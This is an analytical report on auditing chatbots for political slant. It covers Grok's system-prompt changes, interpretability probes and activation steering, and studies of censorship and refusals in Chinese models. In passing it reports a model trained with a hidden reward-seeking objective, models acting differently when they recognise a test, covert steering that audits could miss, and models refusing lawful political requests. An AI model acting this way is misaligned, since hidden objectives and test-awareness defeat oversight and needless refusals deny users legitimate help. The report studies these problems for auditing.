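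The more serious limit is that both sides can approve of an answer that leaves out an inconvenient fact, so an agency would need a separate test of accuracy. Fisher and colleagues could also reply that seeking approval from both sides is itself a value. Stray and colleagues would probably accept this. They defend neutrality as a way to keep the trust of people who disagree, and they don't think every model should be neutral.

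Hall said in 2025 that surveys of this size were too expensive to run regularly, and that AI could not yet predict people's reactions accurately enough to replace the surveys. Stray and colleagues hope to automate their test with simulated respondents checked against real ones. Until someone shows that this works, an agency could use a survey to choose between models once a year, but would have to rely on model graders to check whether a recent update had changed anything.

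## Can an audit detect deliberate political tuning?

Executive Order 14319 forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, but even a good test of a chatbot's answers can't show what its developers intended. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) doesn't explain in its memorandum how an official would prove intent.

### The same answer from different causes

Suppose chatbots from three companies all recommend a higher minimum wage. The first company trained its model on news articles that mostly favoured the policy. At the second, raters preferred answers that supported it, although their guidelines never mentioned wages. At the third, the owner told an engineer to make the chatbot support it. Only the owner's instruction clearly breaks the ban, but all three chatbots could give identical answers.

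A model can easily develop a political slant that nobody ordered. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models trained on human ratings agree most closely with liberal, well-educated people on high incomes. This could simply reflect who the raters were. To separate the possible causes, an auditor has to compare versions of the model and read the company's records.

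| Cause of the slant | What an auditor would expect to find | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The base model already has the slant, and so do other companies' models trained on similar text | The developer may have picked the text for its politics |
| Raters' preferences | The slant appears during post-training, and the guidelines don't mention the subject | An owner can hire raters whose views are predictable |
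| Owner's instruction in the system prompt | The slant starts suddenly and disappears when the auditor runs the model without the prompt | The company may supply an old or incomplete prompt |
| Owner's instruction carried out by fine-tuning | The slant appears between two saved versions, and the new training examples concern the disputed subject | Examples meant to correct an error can look much the same |

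A model that keeps the same political position under different prompts may not have been deliberately tuned to hold it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok-3-mini kept its positions most consistently under different prompts and Mistral-7B least. But none of the prompting techniques tested changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. The models came from several developers, so one developer's instructions can't explain that result.

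Even with complete records, people could dispute what counts as intent. A developer might measure a slant before release and decide that removing it isn't worth the delay, in which case it knew about the slant but arguably never encoded it. An owner might order a change, sincerely believing that the old answer was biased and the new one is neutral. Anthropic also deliberately changes its models' political answers when it trains them to be even-handed, and few people would call that partisan. An auditor therefore has to show that the developer meant to change the answers and that the change favoured a side. Showing that it favoured a side requires relying on one of the contested definitions of neutrality.

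### The changes to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the best public evidence of how political changes happen and how outsiders notice them. In February 2025, users discovered that an update to its system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't absorbed the company's culture.

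On 14 May 2025, Grok's answers began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed quickly because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025). The company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

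The company didn't identify the person responsible. Grok generated replies saying it had been instructed to accept the genocide story as real, but chatbots often generate false explanations of this kind, so the replies are weak evidence. xAI promised extra checks before anyone could change the prompt, constant monitoring, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users might have taken far longer to notice the change if the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa.

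The July incident began with a prompt that xAI did publish. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that the prompt instructed Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Fortune also said it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a separate update to the code that feeds the Grok account on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted Nazi references, sometimes unprompted, and xAI paused its replies the next evening. In an apology that The Post Millennial reprinted, the company said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

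xAI said that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, as The Decoder explains. The company removed the instruction. The replacement prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always to assume bias in the media and on X.

The programmer Simon Willison checked xAI's explanation against the prompts it had published since May. He could not find one of the lines that the company blamed, which described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. An auditor who relied on the published prompts would have missed that line.

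The missing line also matters because the executive order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see. An instruction to distrust the media might qualify if it is published, but it could hardly do so if it is left out, whatever the reason.

### When the owner says what he wants

That month, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. It didn't do so when asked about the best type of mango. Its system prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. For contentious topics, the prompt included an instruction to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder.

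xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for the company's or Musk's view in order to match it. The company then added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". If the explanation is right, Grok's answers leaned towards its owner's politics although nobody had asked for that. An auditor looking for a guilty instruction would have found a prompt that asked for balance. xAI would have had more trouble defending itself if it had noticed the behaviour and left it alone.

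The most direct evidence of intent came from Musk's posts. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk posted that he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his well-known concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The post leaves little doubt that Musk wanted the first answer gone, but an auditor who had only the two answers would have seen an unexplained change.

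Musk could reply that he was removing a bias, since he had complained that Grok repeated "legacy media". But he can't defend the change as correcting a false statement, because the question has no factually correct answer. Replacing a wrong unemployment figure would be easier to defend, even if the correct figure helped his side.

The New York Times tried to measure how much such changes had shifted Grok's answers overall. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The reporters also tested a business version called "Unprompted Grok". Running the same model with different prompts is a good way to show what the prompts do, but it depends on having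 the real prompts, and Willison's discovery suggests that the public history had gaps. The method also can't recreate a model that xAI has since replaced.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). An owner who deliberately pushes a model in one direction can therefore get the opposite result on some subjects. Averaging all 41 answers would hide some of this movement, much as averaging hid Grok's slants in Stray and colleagues' survey.

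The company's formal documents would have helped even less. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. A later model card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

### Finding a political direction inside a model

An auditor with access to a system prompt can read its instructions, but fine-tuning changes only the model's weights, which can't be read as text. Interpretability researchers have looked for patterns of activity inside models that correspond to political views, and an auditor could use such patterns to compare versions of a model.

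In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three small models with public weights. They asked each model to write a statement as if by each of 552 American politicians, including the president and members of the 2019–2021 Congress. While the model processed each request, they recorded the activity of its attention heads (1,024 in Llama 2), which carry information from one part of a text to another.

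Political scientists had already placed these politicians on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on their votes. For each head, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the politician's score $\hat{y}$ from the head's activity $x$, which is a list of numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \theta \cdot x$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction, and the further the activity lies along it, the more conservative the prediction. The researchers trained each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. For the best head in each model, the predicted ranking correlated with the real one at about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. When they shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation was about 0.15. More complicated formulas did no better overall.

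The models might have memorised the scores, which are easy to find online. To check, Kim and colleagues had the models write statements as 400 news outlets would, and applied the same probes without retraining them. The probes' predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, so they had picked up something more general than a list of politicians. The probes also gave opposite readings for the two sides' arguments when applied word by word to an essay on abortion.

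A pattern can track politics without affecting what the model writes. Kim and colleagues tested for an effect by pushing the activity along the direction while the model was writing:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the head's activity, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A negative $\alpha$ should make the text more liberal and a positive one more conservative. The researchers generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate their political slant, after checking that its ratings closely matched those of ten people with mixed politics. When enough heads were pushed, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The method worked best on immigration and abortion. The text tended to become incoherent when $\alpha$ was above 30 or below −30.

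This shows that the direction can change the models' answers, which most black-box tests couldn't establish. It doesn't show that the direction caused the mildly liberal slant the models had without any push. To test that, an auditor would have to suppress the direction and see whether the slant disappeared.

### How a probe can mislead

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, as an auditor might. Tam trained a probe on the model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, then gave the base and chat versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base version often completed them with partisan advocacy, while the chat version gave balanced descriptions on every political prompt.

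The probe's scores covered a range of about 1.75 in the base model but only 0.4 in the chat version. The chat version's scores averaged 0.169, and almost all were on the Republican side of zero. An auditor who relied on the probe would have reported a Republican slant, even though the chat version's answers were balanced.

Tam found that about 68% of the score was a constant that reflected the collection of tweets, not the prompts. Most of the next largest part came from a pattern that responded to formal, structured writing with numbered points and citations. Republicans had used that style more often in the tweets, so the style itself pushed the score towards conservative. The five patterns Tam had linked to recognisable political arguments were completely inactive in the chat version and contributed nothing to the score.

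A vendor could lose a contract over a false alarm of this kind and might struggle to explain why the measurement was wrong. An auditor would need to run the probe on texts whose politics are known but whose style varies, such as a formal essay by a Democrat and an angry tweet by a Republican.

Even a perfect probe would mostly show that the model can recognise political views. A model must be able to tell a Democrat's argument from a Republican's to summarise a debate, so every capable model probably contains something like the direction that Kim and colleagues found. An auditor needs evidence that the model favours one end of that direction when nobody has asked for a partisan answer.

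A single left–right axis can also confuse separate political concepts, as Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. A libertarian who wants both lower taxes and legal drugs, for example, would be hard to place on it. They look for several dimensions instead. Kim and colleagues warn that their results come from American politics and may not apply in less polarised countries. A European auditor would need different probes, perhaps a separate set for each member state.

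Comparing versions is difficult because ordinary post-training changes so much. Tam found that, for a given prompt, only about 28% of the patterns active in the chat version were also active in the base model. The effect of a few hundred politically slanted training examples could be hard to find among the other changes. The auditor would do better to compare the versions saved just before and just after the suspicious training, but only the developer is likely to have them. It would also help to know how much a routine update changes the same measurements.

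### Searching for something hidden

An auditor has to find a change that a developer made on purpose and concealed, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam attempted. The closest test is an "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model with the secret objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

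The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using interpretability, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and didn't find it. This supports the case for white-box audits, but four teams is a very small sample. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. This matters for political audits because a company may be much more willing to show its training examples than its weights.

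The objective in the game was also odd enough to recognise once a team had found it. A model tuned to favour one party slightly would be harder for investigators to notice, and its training data might look like ordinary, well-written essays.

Censored models offer a more realistic test because their developers had a political reason to hide information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they did contain the information. Leaving out the usual chat formatting and putting a few example answers in the prompt each made true answers more common, but no method in the study eliminated the false ones.

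Those researchers knew which subjects to try and could compare the answers with established facts. An auditor looking for covert tuning might not know which subject had been tuned or in which direction. And if the tuning concerned a matter of opinion, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, the auditor would have no suppressed fact to recover. The auditor could show that the model had once answered differently, but that wouldn't prove the earlier answer was the honest one.

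Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI has demonstrated this effect. Apollo wasn't studying politics, but a model might recognise a request for matching essays for and against gun control as a test, and treat the two sides more equally than it would in a real conversation. Auditors could reduce this risk by using real users' questions, or by checking whether the model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use. Protecting those users' privacy would then be a separate problem.

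### The same tools can create a slant

Kim and colleagues tested their direction by pushing the model along it, which is also an easy way to make a model partisan. They warn that "AI product providers" might use such methods to deliver deliberately biased answers while avoiding public debate. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that a similar, simple intervention reliably moved models' political positions in several languages. Hu and colleagues use one set of political directions both to detect opinions and to change them.

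A developer could apply such a push while the model is running, without putting a partisan instruction in the system prompt or slanted examples in the training data. An auditor would have to inspect the code that runs the model or measure the model's activity in the live product to find it. OMB's list of what an agency may ask about doesn't mention this method, but a broad request for any change that affects political answers would cover it.

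Governments could misuse the method too, because officials who can measure a model's position along a political direction can also tell a vendor how far to move it. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an investor's interview with the chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, lists the removal of "ideological biases from foreign-trained models" among the uses of such editing. An American agency that adopted a Chinese model might reasonably want that, but a Chinese regulator could use the same procedure on an American model and describe it the same way.

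Access to weights makes this easier, which is a reason to give it to independent auditors who report their findings rather than to the agency that wants a particular result. It isn't a reason to avoid developing the methods, because developers already have the weights and can publish, buy or reinvent the methods themselves.

### What the rules let an auditor see

The American ban depends on intent, but OMB's memorandum gives officials little access to evidence of it. The Chinese rules and the Digital Services Act don't require proof of a partisan motive, yet both provide for closer inspection. The table compares the access available under each set of rules with the access OpenAI gave four outside organisations in November 2026 for safety work.

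| Evidence | US agency under OMB's memorandum | Chinese officials | Auditor under the Digital Services Act | OpenAI's outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | May ask about training, but the memorandum doesn't ask for data sources | Yes, the provider must explain them | Yes | Yes, relevant parts |
| Weights or internal activity | Should avoid demanding weights | Rules don't say | Probably, where needed for the audit | Some, depending on the assessor |
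| Earlier saved versions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably, where needed | Yes, selected ones |
| Employees | Not mentioned | Provider must give technical help | Yes | Mainly pre-approved ones |
| Internal messages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably, where relevant | No access to Slack |

An American official could ask for Grok's system prompt and would probably learn something from it. The official would find it much harder to discover that an engineer had fine-tuned the model to give an answer the owner asked for. Officials who rely on the Energy Department's clause or GSA's final text have less need to prove that this happened.

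Federal deployments also lack the public scrutiny that exposed the changes to Grok. People could compare Grok's replies on X within minutes, but an agency's chatbot answers staff in private. Hickok notes that the public can't examine the special versions vendors may supply to the government, and objects that users' complaints usually reach only the vendor. The agencies' own reporting processes should help if someone at each agency compares the complaints.

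Chinese officials see more, but they have less need to look for hidden political tuning because the state requires providers to do it. They can judge whether the answers comply without establishing intent. Under European rules, an auditor could investigate a deliberate change as part of a provider's assessment of election risks. A company that let its owner rewrite political answers overnight, with no review, would have trouble showing that it managed those risks diligently.

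A company can give outside assessors deeper access if it chooses to, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR as assessors. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow them, depending on their task, to examine saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to speak to the researchers responsible. None of the four is assigned to look for political slant. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults.

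Goodfire's work comes closest to the methods described above. Its researchers will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models during training, so they could in principle look for a political direction and see when it began to affect answers. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts somewhat in favour of its independence.

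Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an engineer in a political audit described an unwritten order from an executive, the restriction on publishing what employees say could keep that account out of the report.

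Critics say the access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

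Lack of access to Slack messages may be tolerable in safety testing, since much of the evidence is in the models and training records. It would be a serious gap in an audit of intent. An assessor could compare two saved versions of a model, find that the answers on immigration had shifted, and trace the shift to a batch of new examples, but the reason for adding them might appear only in a message between two colleagues.

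The American government can get such messages in other ways. If the Justice Department suspects that a vendor lied about its compliance, the False Claims Act lets it demand documents and testimony before suing. The Act also lets an employee who knows of a fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An engineer who was ordered to slant a model, and then saw the company certify it as neutral, could supply proof that no probe or set of test questions would. Such a case would be weaker under GSA's more lenient final clause.

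## Do the requirements change what models say?

Political requirements may not change models' answers, though supporters expect them to improve the answers and critics expect them to distort them. Even without them, a Chinese model could repeat the government's position on Taiwan because most of its training text does, and OpenAI could make ChatGPT more even-handed because customers complained.

Three comparisons would help isolate a rule's effect. Researchers can ask the same questions of models subject to the rule and models outside it. They can test models released before and after the rule took effect. They can also check whether training text alone would have produced the same answers, for example by comparing a base model with its chat version. Research on Chinese models includes some of each, but there is much less evidence for the United States and the EU.

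### Four ways to withhold an answer

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard" censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from "soft" censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down something important. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. It was usually either hard or soft and rarely both, so counting refusals, the easiest way to measure censorship, could make a heavily censored model look open.

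Chinese models also make false statements and repeat official phrases. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, and Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, recorded these examples:

| Form | Example | Difficulty for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Asked about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek's R1 apologises and says it can't answer | The refusal may come from the model or from a filter |
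| Omission | Asked about internet censorship, a model describes lawful management and never mentions the Great Firewall | Someone has to decide what a full answer includes |
| False statement | A model calls the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist | The model may simply not know |
| Official phrasing | Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 calls Taiwan an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory" | The model may be repeating its training text |

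### The same questions for Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations, so that one odd answer would have little effect on the result.

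When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The difference in false answers was less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at around 8%, were within the American models' range of 6–10%. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes. A model from 2023 might have lacked information about who Liu Xiaobo was, perhaps because censors had already removed most of the material about him from Chinese websites.

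Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the refusals, and the results fit neither well. All the models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than the country where the developer was based. If Chinese training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the difference between Chinese models and the others. The two groups were also much closer on the 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should have done badly too if they were simply weaker or built for customers with different tastes.

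The study's evidence of change over time is weaker. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But it is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference. Chinese internet companies also had to censor content long before 2023, so even a clear jump in refusals would show only the effect of the Measures beyond that of the older rules. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

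Most of the models are also old. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese model from 2025 that they tested.

### What current models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design on newer models. Each request was for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and had three versions that differed only in whether the names of the cities and the government were Chinese, foreign or invented. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but in the Chinese version it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

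| Models tested in English | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A generally cautious model would refuse all three versions about equally often, so general caution can't explain the 62-point gap in the first row. The American models, which no Chinese regulator approves, also have a gap of about 23 points. Their refusals may be meant to protect users from the risks of organising in China. Subtracting their gap from the Chinese models' gap leaves about 39 points, a rough estimate of how much more sensitive the Chinese models are. This estimate doesn't isolate the Measures' effect, because the two groups also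 differ in training text, design and company policy.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of a government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The Measures also single out services with "the capacity for social mobilization". This evidence makes political control a more convincing explanation for the refusals than a general avoidance of controversy.

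Companies may be restricting more than the state would. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests rather than answer them, three of the four correctly identified 95% as not organising anyone. The models could therefore tell criticism from organising but often refused both. A company that could lose its permit over one bad answer has an obvious reason to train a model this way, though the study can't show that this is why the companies did so.

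In Chinese, the models refused outright less often but deflected more, recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help made up only part of that difference.

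Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election, with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models seemed 18 points more reluctant on the political requests, but randomly relabelling the eight models would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The gap disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. So there is good evidence that current Chinese models are unusually restrictive about China, but not that they are unusually restrictive about politics in general.

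*InfoOps Bench* (2026) supports this. It tested 19 models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but 18% of those involving China-critical claims. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests. For ten models, the two rates differed by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the benign ones.

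### When the training text is already censored

China's media controls can affect a model even if no rule about AI applies to it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven Western models in simplified Chinese characters, used mainly in mainland China, and in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can be written in either form, which avoids the usual problem of imperfect translation. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but in traditional characters it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

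The researchers compared refusals, emotional tone, word associations and similarity to censored text, which they measured with a classifier they built that distinguished censored from uncensored text with 91% accuracy. Every model showed some sign of bias, but the measures often gave conflicting results. The classifier rated answers in simplified characters as more censored for GPT-4o, Llama and the Gemini models, but answers in traditional characters as more censored for the Claude models. Some models also showed differences on the control questions. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences between the places that use each script could explain part of the result.

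Waight, Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* because they changed the training text themselves. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of all the Chinese documents and as much as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media. Fortune (2026) lists Claude and GPT-4 models among those that did so, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

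Waight and colleagues then gave Meta's Llama 2 additional training on state-coordinated media. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. The effect also spread to other languages. When human raters compared commercial models' answers without knowing which language each came from, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75% of the time.

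Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 countries. When a country had little press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to its government in that country's language. This is a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment it suggests that a government can influence foreign models without regulating them.

Refusals more likely come from fine-tuning and filters than from censored training text. American models learn from some of the same Chinese text, yet they almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions. Censored text is, however, a good explanation for a favourable tone or a gap in knowledge.

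### Telling a filter from the model

Researchers can sometimes detect a filter by reading the data that a chatbot's server sends to a browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, did this for five services in March 2025. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the server sent the model's complete answer, which named Xi Jinping, but separate software removed it and the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

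Ablove and colleagues tested 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 240 versions in all. Baidu's service blocked 186 of them at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The services could block a question on arrival, during or after a web search, or while the model was writing. Blocking on arrival was very consistent, but blocking of answers was erratic. Counting each service separately, answers to 349 question versions were blocked at least once, but only 29 were blocked all five times. This would be expected if the filter reacts to particular words, because the model words its answer differently each time.

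These figures show only what the filters did. A service with a low count isn't necessarily open, because the model itself may have learned to avoid the subject.

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek's own hosted version. Twelve produced an error or a blank. Six times as many, 72 topics or about 11%, produced an answer with none of the topic's key words, even though the reasoning had mentioned the topic. Neither result occurred with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage of 2021. The key-word test is crude, since it misses answers that name the topic but say nothing useful about it.

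Qiu and colleagues also had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning, then compared them with R1's own answers. R1's answers more often left out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. The comparison shows that information was lost between R1's reasoning and its answers, but not whether R1 or a later filter removed it.

### Hosted and downloaded versions of R1

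DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without DeepSeek's filters. If the censorship disappears when the model runs this way, the filters were causing it. Versions of this test in two studies gave conflicting results.

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 also censors when people run it privately. They collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored and other models answered. R1 responded to 97% of them with positive, template-like statements about China and refused only 3%, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. These percentages don't measure how often R1 censors in general, because the researchers had chosen only questions it censored. They therefore wrote 2,880 new questions on 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

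*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared DeepSeek's own R1 service with a copy hosted by Amazon. It measured how far each version's answers to 100 questions about China differed from those of other, mostly Western, models. Only DeepSeek's service stood out clearly. On 100 questions about sensitive American issues, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This suggests that DeepSeek adds something to its own service.

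Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured how unusual the answers were, while Naseh and colleagues looked for specific kinds of censored response. Amazon may also have set the model up differently, and Casademunt and colleagues showed with Qwen3 that chat formatting alone can affect how often a model gives truthful answers. But it's hard to see how a model that repeated official phrases on most sensitive subjects in one study could look ordinary in the other. Testing both versions with the same questions and settings would probably resolve the conflict.

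Other evidence also suggests that some of the censorship is in the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and found that they diverged most on subjects sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such divergence. This agrees with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5 began to favour China only after post-training. These findings don't show that Alibaba intended the change, since post-training alters many things at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identified a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Qwen3 that it labels alignment with the Chinese government.

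Several layers shape what a model says. Training text affects what it knows and how it describes the government, fine-tuning can teach it to refuse or recite, and filters catch some of what remains. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes much the same point using R1, and adds that outsiders can't separate the layers this way when a company keeps its weights private.

### What foreign users inherit

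A business outside China that connects to a Chinese company's own service also gets the filters, even for work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked models routine questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions when used through Moonshot's own service and none when used through another provider. Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

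Refusals like these were rare, and an analyst would at least notice them. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, which a travel company might find harder to understand. Pan and Xu suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

Downloading the weights removes the provider's filters but not the effects of training. In *InfoOps Bench*, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts sent to Kimi K3. A foreign company that ran the model itself would avoid those blocks but might still get refusals from the model.

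A model built from a censored one isn't always censored. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. On the questions that R1 had censored, these models gave censored answers at most 0.3% of the time. The training answers may have contained very little about Chinese politics.

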